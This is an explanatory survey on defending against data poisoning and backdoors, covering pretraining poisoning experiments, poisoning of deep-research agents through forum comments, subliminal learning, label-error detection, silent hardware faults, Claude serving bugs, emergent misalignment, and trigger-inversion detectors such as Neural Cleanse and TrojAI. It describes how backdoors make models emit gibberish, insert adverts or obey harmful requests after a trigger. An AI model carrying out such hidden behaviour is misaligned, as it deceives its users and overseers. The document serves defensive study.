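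*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on a mathematics dataset containing 5,040 harmless examples and 100 poisoned ones, which an attacker had contributed to make the finished model reveal private data. Three anomaly detectors examined the questions, the answers and both together, and a language model judged each example for relevance, safety and privacy. Most of these configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

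### How few documents are enough

Until 2025, most researchers described pretraining attacks by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controlled. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who needed 0.1% of it would have to plant an unrealistic number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed percentage, in the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to then.

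The experiment used 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per weight, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random, and each combination of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents was repeated three times.

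Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts a text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the *i*-th of *n* tokens, then

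perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested.

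The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made hardly any difference to the attack's success. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

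The finding covers only models of up to 13 billion weights and simple behaviours that researchers can measure during pretraining, such as writing gibberish and changing language. Nobody knows whether a subtler behaviour, such as inserting security flaws into code under certain conditions, would need more documents. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, and in the researchers' tests, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant removed the backdoors planted during pretraining. The researchers caution that those tests used small models and a simple form of later training, and they cite earlier work in which backdoors planted during fine-tuning persisted in larger models.

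### What a good filter leaves behind

If a fixed number of documents is enough, poison becomes rarer as datasets grow, and this makes screening harder. Suppose a dataset contains 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The outcome is as follows:

| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 225 | 25 |
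| Clean documents | about 1,000,000 | about 99,000,000 |

The filter may be worth using as a precaution. The developer loses 1% of the data, and the 25 poisoned documents that remain are fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500 documents, and about 250 will get through.

The filter is almost useless for finding out whether someone poisoned the data. Only about one flagged document in 4,400 is poisoned, and a person who spent a minute on each flagged document would need eight working years to read them all. The total number of flags doesn't help either, because a clean dataset would also produce about a million. The false positive rate would have to fall to about two in a million for half of the flags to be correct. A filter can still be useful if another clue, such as a suspicious website or a known failure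 of the model (see the section on what to do after an alarm), lets the examiner search a much smaller set of documents.

### Filters based on fluency

The table assumes a detection rate of 90%, which text filters can rarely achieve. One of the most common filters uses a small language model to compute the perplexity of each text and flags texts with high values. It was designed for attacks that use strings of odd words or random characters, so it should catch documents like those in Souly and colleagues' study, which contain hundreds of random tokens. An attacker can avoid it by writing normal sentences.

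Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested such filters on text that a system reads while answering a question. A deep-research agent is a program that uses a language model to search the web and write a report with sources. They noticed that agents kept finding the same pages for many different questions on a topic, including popular Reddit threads, where anyone can add a comment. In a simulation that did not change the real web, they added about 13 words recommending an invented restaurant, product or service to one frequently found page per topic. When the altered text reached the agent, the final report mentioned the invented name in 38% to 51% of cases, depending on the agent.

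They then compared 300 passages containing poison with 300 clean passages of the same length from the same kinds of websites. The poisoned passages were more fluent, because a language model had written the additions and people write untidily on forums. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.675, and two related measures scored 0.650 and 0.615, but these figures evidently describe filters that treat fluent text as suspicious. The usual filter removes awkward text, so it would do worse than chance, throwing away genuine comments and keeping the poison.

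Other defences also have drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues calculated that having a language model check every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, but they didn't test how well it would detect poison. They also blocked eight large websites with user-written content, including Reddit and Wikipedia. This stopped the attack on those sites and lowered the reports' average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers doubt that the score reflects what readers lose, since blocking also removes ordinary users' experiences. After they published an early version of the paper, moderators of a forum on medical supplements reported that people were already trying such attacks there.

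*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found the same reversal in training data. In this attack, someone publishes a benchmark with poisoned training examples, presented as a way to improve a model's score on it. The poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones in all three tasks. The paper also tested a filter based on loss, which flags examples whose answers the model still predicts badly after some training. The poisoned answers were easier to learn than the clean ones, so the filter's AUROC was 0.029 in one task and 0.000 in the other two.

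An AUROC of zero means that the filter ranked every poisoned example below every clean one. Reversing the ranking would have separated this data perfectly, but the examiner doesn't know in advance which direction to use. A filter has to flag high perplexity to catch random tokens and low perplexity to catch the benchmark attack. Flagging both extremes would catch more kinds of attack but also discard more clean text. In the test on web passages, even the right direction gave an AUROC of only 0.675.

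### Traits that pass through harmless data

All these methods assume that a poisoned example can be identified from its content or from the model's reaction to it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which the content offers no clue. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers instructed one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on these numbers alone. The data contained no mention of cats, yet the student sometimes picked up the teacher's preference and could answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

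Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Another group found it in one of Google's models. Researchers still dispute how general it is. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the same numbers could be harmless to a student trained in another way, and the examiner would need to know the training method as well as the data.

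A preference for cats does no damage, but an examiner who read every line of those numbers would have no reason to remove any of them, and a search for suspicious words would also find nothing. A record of where the data came from would help. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, so a dataset's bill of materials should name the model that generated each part and include the instructions it was given. If that model later turns out to be corrupted, the examiner can find the data it produced and retrain without it, even if the data looks harmless.

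## Finding accidental faults in data, hardware and software

Annotators mislabel examples, processors miscalculate, and software updates break things that used to work. Some of these faults go unnoticed for weeks because they look like ordinary variation.

### Confident learning

To find wrong labels, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, compared each label with the prediction of a classifier that had not trained on that example. Their method works as follows:

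1. Split the dataset into parts (the researchers mostly used four). Train a classifier on all parts but one, and have it predict class probabilities for the part left out. Repeat until every example has a prediction. A network can memorise wrong labels that it trained on, so only these out-of-sample predictions are useful.
2. Compute a threshold for each class, which is the average probability that the classifier gives to the class among the examples that carry its label.
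3. For each example, find the classes whose threshold its probability reaches, and take the most probable of them as the likely true class. If it reaches none, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples for each pair of given label and likely true class. Where the two differ, the label is probably wrong.

In symbols, if *n*ⱼ examples carry the label *j* and p̂ⱼ(x) is the predicted probability of class *j* for example *x*, the threshold is

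tⱼ = (1/*n*ⱼ) Σ p̂ⱼ(x), summed over the examples labelled *j*.

Take eight photographs of traffic signs:

| Image | Label | Probability of "stop" | Probability of "speed limit" | Likely true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop | 0.95 | 0.05 | stop |
| B | stop | 0.90 | 0.10 | stop |
| C | stop | 0.85 | 0.15 | stop |
| D | stop | 0.10 | 0.90 | speed limit |
| E | speed limit | 0.05 | 0.95 | speed limit |
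| F | speed limit | 0.15 | 0.85 | speed limit |
| G | speed limit | 0.55 | 0.45 | not counted |
| H | speed limit | 0.85 | 0.15 | stop |

The threshold for "stop" is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10)/4 = 0.70, and the threshold for "speed limit" is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.45 + 0.15)/4 = 0.60. The method flags D and H. Flagging every label that differs from the most probable class would be simpler, but it would also flag G, where the classifier was close to guessing.

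The counts also give an estimate of the error rate. One of the four "stop" labels is probably wrong. Of the three counted images labeled "speed limit", one is probably mislabeled, which scales up to 1.33 of all four images with that label. That makes an estimated 2.33 errors in eight labels, or 29%.

Northcutt and his co-authors tested the method on CIFAR-10 after deliberately changing 20% of the labels. It found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels. Only 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong, so a person has to check the flagged examples before anyone deletes or relabels them.

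The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, not on the individual example. The stop signs with yellow stickers break this assumption if an annotator labels all of them as speed-limit signs. The mistake then appears in every part of the dataset. Each classifier learns it from the parts it trains on and predicts "speed limit" for the stickered signs in the part left out. These predictions match the wrong labels, so the method flags none of the signs. A poisoned dataset like the one Gu and colleagues built could go undetected for the same reason.

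### How many labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used test sets, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. It was 5.83% for the image benchmark ImageNet. These rates are lower limits because nobody checked the examples that the method hadn't flagged.

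More thorough checks have since found more errors. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel the ImageNet validation images covered by the 2021 survey. The team judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, twice the earlier figure. Part of the difference arises because they also revised the definitions of many classes. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

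In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages in the standard benchmark for sorting documents into types. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Confident learning with its default settings found less than a quarter of the wrong labels in the test set and underestimated the error rate by a factor of two to six.

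The best published model's predictions match 98.8% of this benchmark's labels. If about a tenth of the labels are wrong, the model must be reproducing most of the mistakes. It can because many of the mistakes follow a pattern and because 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. When a classifier has learned the mistakes, its predictions will match the wrong labels, which probably explains much of confident learning's poor result. The problem may get worse as models improve, since Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones.

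Wrong test labels can also make a sound model look corrupted. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the examples it checked from two datasets that test whether models can translate sentences into formal logic. Leading language models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected answers. The problem is worse in collections of examples that models tend to get wrong, such as the image benchmark ImageNet-Hard. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found no correct label on 32% of the benchmark's ImageNet pictures for which a reliable annotation exists. An examiner who gathers wrong answers as evidence of corruption should therefore check the labels first.

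### Processors that return wrong results

In silent data corruption, a processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error. The error-correcting memory and hashes that protect stored weights can't catch this, because they detect changes to data after it is stored, and this result was already wrong when it was computed. The cause is usually a manufacturing defect or an ageing component, and the fault may appear only at certain temperatures or under heavy load.

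Large training runs use thousands of processors for weeks, so even rare faults matter. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites Google's report of disruptions every one to two weeks during Gemini training and Meta's report of six incidents in a 54-day run. Both figures date from before 2025 and cover only corruption that engineers noticed. The 2025 and 2026 experiments described here measure how faults affect a model, not how often they occur in large runs.

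Altenbernd and his co-authors trained small language models on a single graphics processor, flipped chosen bits in the inputs to its matrix multiplications, and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without faults. Only flips in a number's exponent measurably affected the loss. Most of the serious damage came from flips in the backward pass, which computes the gradient (how the loss would change with each weight), rather than in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions.

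The clearest symptom there was a jump in the gradient norm, the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. The norm stayed near 2 in most runs but rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and occasionally to infinity, in some runs with faults in the backward pass. Faults in the forward pass mostly caused brief disturbances. In the part of the forward pass that computes how strongly the model relates each token to the others, values jumped to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰.

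In the experiment that compared different calculations, every run with faults ended with different weights from the matching fault-free run, even when the loss looked normal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found the same on faulty machines from a real data centre, where the weights drifted apart while the loss stayed similar. An examiner who sees only the loss curve may miss this kind of corruption.

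### Tests for faulty hardware

The most direct test is to repeat a calculation. If engineers fix the random seeds and the order of operations, the same training step on the same data should give exactly the same numbers, and any difference suggests a fault. The second calculation should run on another machine, since a permanently damaged chip may make the same mistake twice.

Repeating every step would roughly double the computation. Altenbernd and his co-authors therefore repeat a step only when its symptoms look suspicious, which limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, repeat only the part of the forward pass where they found that faults had lasting effects. Together with two other safeguards, this added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Both teams used artificial faults and small models, so the results may not hold for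 a run on thousands of processors.

A checksum can test a matrix multiplication without repeating it. If C = AB, the column sums of C must equal the column sums of A multiplied by B. For example:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The columns of A add up to (4, 6), and (4, 6) times B is (62, 72), which matches the column sums of C. If the chip had returned 51 instead of 50, the second sum would have been 73. Real programs have to allow for small rounding differences. The method also checks only part of the computation. Altenbernd and colleagues report that the researchers who studied faulty data-centre machines had little success with it, apparently because the faults lay outside the circuits that multiply matrices.

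Monitoring the gradient norm takes almost no extra compute, but engineers have to measure it before clipping, which scales large gradients down to a fixed size. A simple upper limit isn't enough to identify a fault, because the gradients of a healthy language model vary and sometimes reach extreme values. A high norm is stronger evidence of a fault if another symptom appears in the same training step, such as a jump in the loss or a result that isn't a valid number.

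Engineers can also compare machines. Often, each machine holds a copy of the weights and processes different data, and the machines then average their gradients and make the same update. Comparing hashes of the copies reveals a machine whose weights differ from the others. It doesn't reveal a wrong gradient that entered the average, because every machine then applies the same wrong update.

Node screening tests individual machines for faults. Engineers take a server, or node, out of the cluster, run a fixed job whose correct result they know, and compare the output with that result bit by bit. They may have to run the job for a long time under heavy load, because many defects appear only under stress. A pass therefore makes a fault less likely but doesn't rule it out.

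### Three bugs in Claude's servers

A correctly trained model can still give bad answers if the servers run it incorrectly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded the answers of Claude models between August and early September 2025.

| Bug | Dates | Effect | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | From 5 August; Anthropic began deploying the fix on 4 September | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
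| Output corruption | 25 August to 2 September | Unlikely tokens became likely, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share published |
| Compiler bug | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 and 12 September | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share published |

The routing error became much worse on 29 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

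The compiler bug had a longer history. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. On Google's TPU chips, the compiled program ran some steps with 32-bit numbers and others with 16-bit numbers. The steps sometimes produced different results for which token was most probable, and that token could then be dropped from consideration. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a second fault that the workaround had been hiding. A fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests.

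This fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually isolated it in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on the TPUs. Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one. Comparing two implementations on the same input is a useful general test for serving faults.

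Anthropic's usual checks had missed all three bugs. Engineers ran benchmarks, tried the model themselves and released changes to small groups first, but the benchmarks didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A bug that affects only a small share of answers also barely changes an average score. If a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly and a bug spoils 0.8% of its answers, the score falls by about 0.6 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for random variation. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

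Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters before each release and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, where routing errors can show up. User complaints had led to the investigation, and the company asked users to send more.

### A similar failure in 2026

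Seven months later Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about three changes to the software around its models. On 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make answers faster. On 26 March it released an update meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt to limit the length of answers, and the quality of the code fell.

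Only the second change was strictly a bug. Anthropic made the other two deliberately and misjudged their effects, so checking that the prompt was approved and signed would have raised no alarm. Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. The prompt change passed weeks of internal testing. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it wants more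 of its staff to use the public version.

### Faulty lessons with broad effects

Faulty training data can also change how a language model behaves on subjects the data doesn't cover. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) induces it with questions about money and subtly risky answers, such as advice to invest emergency savings in volatile assets. The test for misalignment consists of 56 open-ended questions, and another language model grades the answers. A careless contractor could accidentally supply advice similar to what researchers write deliberately for these experiments.

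*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested how much incorrect training data it takes to make a model misaligned, and whether the change is detectable in its activations before it appears in its answers. The researchers fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples each, varying the share that was incorrect. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and, in a mild form, at 75% for code. A pattern in the activations that the researchers called a "toxic persona" was already more active at 5% incorrect data, when the ordinary evaluation still found no misaligned answers.

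In this experiment, the internal signal was more sensitive than the ordinary test. "Earlier" here means at a lower share of bad data, across separately trained models, not earlier in one training run. The examiner needs the model from before fine-tuning to measure the increase, and has to know which pattern to look for.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) did follow models during training and got a less encouraging result. It tracked the size of the gradients and the direction of the weight changes, and neither reliably coincided with changes in behaviour. The misalignment depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. Because these two signals differ from the "toxic persona", the result doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it gives examiners little reason to trust internal signals in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) expresses doubt that explanations based on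 a model's internals will hold for other datasets. It proposes studying the training data instead, by measuring how similar it is to what the original model already represents.

How early an internal signal seems to appear also depends on the ordinary test it is compared with. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the measured rate of misalignment varies with the questions, the judge and the threshold, and that a low overall rate can hide large shifts in individual behaviours. A more detailed test might therefore have found something in the models that scored zero. Wrong answers can also result from lost knowledge rather than misalignment. When a model is fine-tuned on a contractor's data, an examiner can keep the original and compare the two on each behaviour separately and on a test of plain knowledge.

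## Testing image and text classifiers for a hidden trigger

If an examiner has only the finished classifier, testing possible triggers one by one is impractical. Even a 4 × 4 patch of black or white pixels has 65,536 possible patterns, without counting other colours or positions. Trigger inversion instead uses the network's gradients to work out what a trigger would have to look like, while weight analysis does not require this search.

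### Finding the smallest trigger for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the form of trigger inversion that later methods build on. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Getting a clean traffic-sign classifier to label every image "speed limit" takes large changes to the images. If the classifier has a backdoor triggered by a yellow sticker, changing the few pixels under the sticker is enough. For each class, the examiner therefore measures how small a change will make the classifier assign all images to it, then looks for a class that needs a much smaller change than the rest.

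This requires the weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images. The change has two parts. The mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and the pattern Δ holds a colour for each. Applied to an image *x*, they give

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. The same mask and pattern must work on all the images. For a target class *t*, the search minimises

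ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's output, ℓ is the loss, which is low when the network answers *t*, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels changed. The number λ sets how much a small mask matters. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a class, and adjust the mask and pattern by gradient descent, as in training, while the weights stay fixed.
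2. Raise or lower λ along the way, so that the mask shrinks but more than 99% of the images still end up in the chosen class.
3. Repeat for every class, and record the size of each mask.
4. Check whether any mask is unusually small.

### Deciding what counts as unusually small

Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits gives these mask sizes for the digits 0 to 9:

95, 102, 98, 110, 91, 105, 99, 101, 97, 22

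The median is 98.5. The distances from it are 3.5, 3.5, 0.5, 11.5, 7.5, 6.5, 0.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 76.5, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 3.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, which gives about 5.19. Each class then gets the score

|size − median| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The mask of 22 scores 76.5/5.19, or about 14.7, far above the usual threshold of 2. The mask of 110 also exceeds it, at 2.2, but only small masks count as evidence of a backdoor, because a large mask means the class is harder to reach than the others. The examiner would suspect a backdoor that turns other digits into a 9.

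The mean and standard deviation would work less well, because the outlier distorts both. Here it pulls the mean down to 92 and pushes the standard deviation up to about 24, so its score would be only 2.9. The outlier has little effect on the median as long as most classes are clean. Wang and colleagues assume most are, because an attacker who plants many backdoors in one model is more likely to be discovered.

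### What Neural Cleanse found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored image classifiers, with between 10 and 2,622 classes, and their clean versions. Every backdoored model had a class with a score above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. The test always flagged the true target class, but in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes it also flagged 23 classes that were not the target.

With so many classes, some false flags are likely. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of the clean classes, or 29 in this model, would fall below the lower threshold. But chance can't be the whole explanation, because the clean version of the same recogniser had no flagged classes. Wang and colleagues regard such flags as a useful warning, since these classes are easier to attack.

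The search took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for the face recogniser. For the largest models, a full search could take 17 days. Most of the search time goes into refining masks whose approximate size is already clear, so the researchers paused the search early and finished it only for the 100 most suspicious classes and a random sample of 100 others. This cut the time for the face recogniser from 5.2 hours to 1.3 hours.

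The reconstructed triggers all worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they didn't always resemble the originals. In the four models that the researchers had poisoned following Gu and colleagues' method, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the right place, sometimes with pixels missing. In the other two, which came from an attack that designs its trigger to activate particular neurons, the search found a different pattern, in a different part of the image and less than a fifth of the original's size. A reconstructed trigger is therefore good evidence that a shortcut exists, but staff told to watch for that exact pattern may miss the one the attacker uses.

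### Triggers that escape the search

Neural Cleanse works best when a small trigger sends images of every class to the same target. The testers in IARPA's TrojAI programme deliberately built backdoors without these properties, as Reese and colleagues describe:

- A class-conditional trigger affects only one class. A red polygon might turn class 2 into class 3 and do nothing elsewhere. To teach the network this exception, the testers also put the polygon on images of other classes and left their labels correct.
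- Some triggers work only in one position, such as the bottom left of a sign, or only in one colour.
- A filter, such as a sepia tint, changes the whole image, so the search has no small patch to find.

Class-conditional triggers make the search much slower, because the examiner has to try every pair of source and target classes. The face recogniser has about 1.6 million such pairs. At 14.6 seconds per pair, the search would take nine months instead of 5.2 hours.

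Several TrojAI teams developed faster or broader searches. K-Arm runs a few search steps for one class at a time, then favours classes whose masks are small or shrinking fast. It also picks some classes at random, because the target class may not stand out early. In one TrojAI model, the target class still had a larger mask than many others until the fifth round. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another older tool. To handle filters, UNICORN also searches for a transformation of the image, for example into frequencies, in which the trigger simply replaces some values. Across eight kinds of attack, its reconstructed triggers succeeded on 95.6% of inputs on average.

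An attacker can also split a trigger between a picture and a question about it, so that neither half works alone. For models that answer such questions, one team searched for both halves together, which raised the detection AUROC from 0.6 to 0.92.

A better search also finds more shortcuts that nobody planted (see the section on what to do after an alarm). A tool called Ex-Ray tries to filter them out by comparing the neurons that separate two classes in clean images with the neurons through which a candidate trigger works. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger probably exploits an ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray discards it. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's overall accuracy by 25%.

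### Triggers made of words

Gradient descent moves in small steps, which suits pixels but not words, since there is nothing halfway between "good" and "table". PICCOLO, a tool for text classifiers that another group in the programme developed, gets around this as follows:

1. Represent each input word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. An ordinary word has a probability of 1 for itself and 0 for all others.
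2. Insert an unknown word, with adjustable probabilities, into a set of sample sentences.
3. Adjust the probabilities by gradient descent to push the classifier towards a wrong answer.
4. Take the words that end up with the highest probabilities, and test whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them.

The last step is necessary because the search seldom recovers a whole phrase of unknown length, and fragments of the trigger may not often fool the model. But a backdoored classifier still tends to react strongly to single words from its trigger. Another team found a related sign in backdoored versions of BERT, a Google language model that many text classifiers build on. The trigger word drew the model's attention (the weight it gives to each word when it interprets the others) whatever the rest of the sentence was about.

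### Looking for traces in the weights

For weight analysis, the examiner computes summary figures, called features, for each layer: the smallest and largest weights, the mean, the standard deviation, and the largest singular values, which measure how much the layer stretches its inputs along its main directions. A 20-layer network with ten features per layer becomes a list of 200 numbers. The examiner computes these lists for many networks known to be clean or backdoored, trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart, and applies it to the suspect model's list.

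The known networks are needed because no single value is suspicious in itself. A largest weight of 1.7 may be normal for one architecture and extreme for another, and the normal range also depends on the task and training settings. Someone therefore has to train dozens or hundreds of similar networks and guess which attacks to include. After that, each check is quick. One TrojAI team took about ten minutes to assess all the malware detectors in one round.

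Another team tested whether logistic regression, a linear classifier, could distinguish backdoored models from clean ones by their weights. This method multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the model is backdoored. To limit the number of coefficients, the team selected the layers and then the 1,000 individual weights that best separated the known examples. If a clean reference model was available, the team first subtracted its weights, leaving only the differences.

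The order of the neurons makes it difficult to compare weights between networks. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, moves the network's weights to other positions without changing its behaviour. Two networks trained from different random starting points therefore have no matching positions to compare. Sorting each layer's weights by size solves this but discards where each weight was. On digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. On one group of TrojAI's image classifiers, it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80. Training for that group had typically begun from an existing model, so the positions did match and sorting removed useful information.

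One test can work without a collection of example networks. It adds up the last-layer weights leading to each class. A trigger that works on every image has to override the features of all other classes, so the target class tends to accumulate large positive weights. If the sums for five classes were 3.8, 4.0, 4.1, 4.4 and 9.0, the last would stand out. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap between the suspected outlier and its nearest value by the whole range. Here that gives 4.6/5.2, or 0.88, out of a maximum of 1. How much the sums vary in clean networks depends on the architecture, so known examples still help to set the threshold. Like Neural Cleanse, the test is designed for triggers that work on all classes.

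### How TrojAI tested detectors

In February 2019 IARPA announced TrojAI, a programme to develop software that could check a finished model before deployment. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the programme to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. Teams led by the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International built the detectors. NIST and three other research institutions built the tests.

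Over the programme, the testers trained 19,264 models for 27 datasets and planted backdoors in about half of them.

| Domain | Datasets | Models | Example of a planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6 | 6,882 | A phrase changes the answer |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | A polygon turns one traffic sign into another |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | Chosen file features make malware look harmless |
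| Agents that learn by trial and error | 4 | 1,912 | A cross of lava squares makes the agent steer into lava |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | A patch makes the model overlook a zebra |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | A phrase makes the model add an advertisement |

For each detection round, the testers published a set of labelled models for training and kept a test set on NIST's servers. The teams had to submit complete programs, which ran there without network access. This stopped the teams from inspecting the test models by hand and showed whether the software worked without its authors' help. The training sets shrank over time, from 1,000 models in the first round to as few as one clean and one backdoored model, because a real examiner rarely has a large collection of models.

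A badly trained model can look backdoored because it also makes consistent mistakes. The testers therefore released only models that met an accuracy standard, and tried to make them robust against adversarial examples. False alarms were still a major problem, and the teams had to add filters to remove them.

The programme at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model the probability *p* of having a backdoor, and *y* is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, then

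cross-entropy = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

averaged over all models. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. Giving a clean model a probability of 0.6 costs 0.92, and giving it 0.99 costs 4.6. The teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving their detectors. The programme then switched to AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

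### Results by domain

Reese and colleagues include results that the teams reported for their own methods. The table gives the AUROC of two forms of weight analysis, one using summary statistics and the other logistic regression, and of the best other result that the logistic regression team listed.

| Task and date of the round | Summary statistics | Logistic regression | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|
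| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Malware in PDF files, December 2022 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Agent crossing lava, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Agent crossing random lava, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
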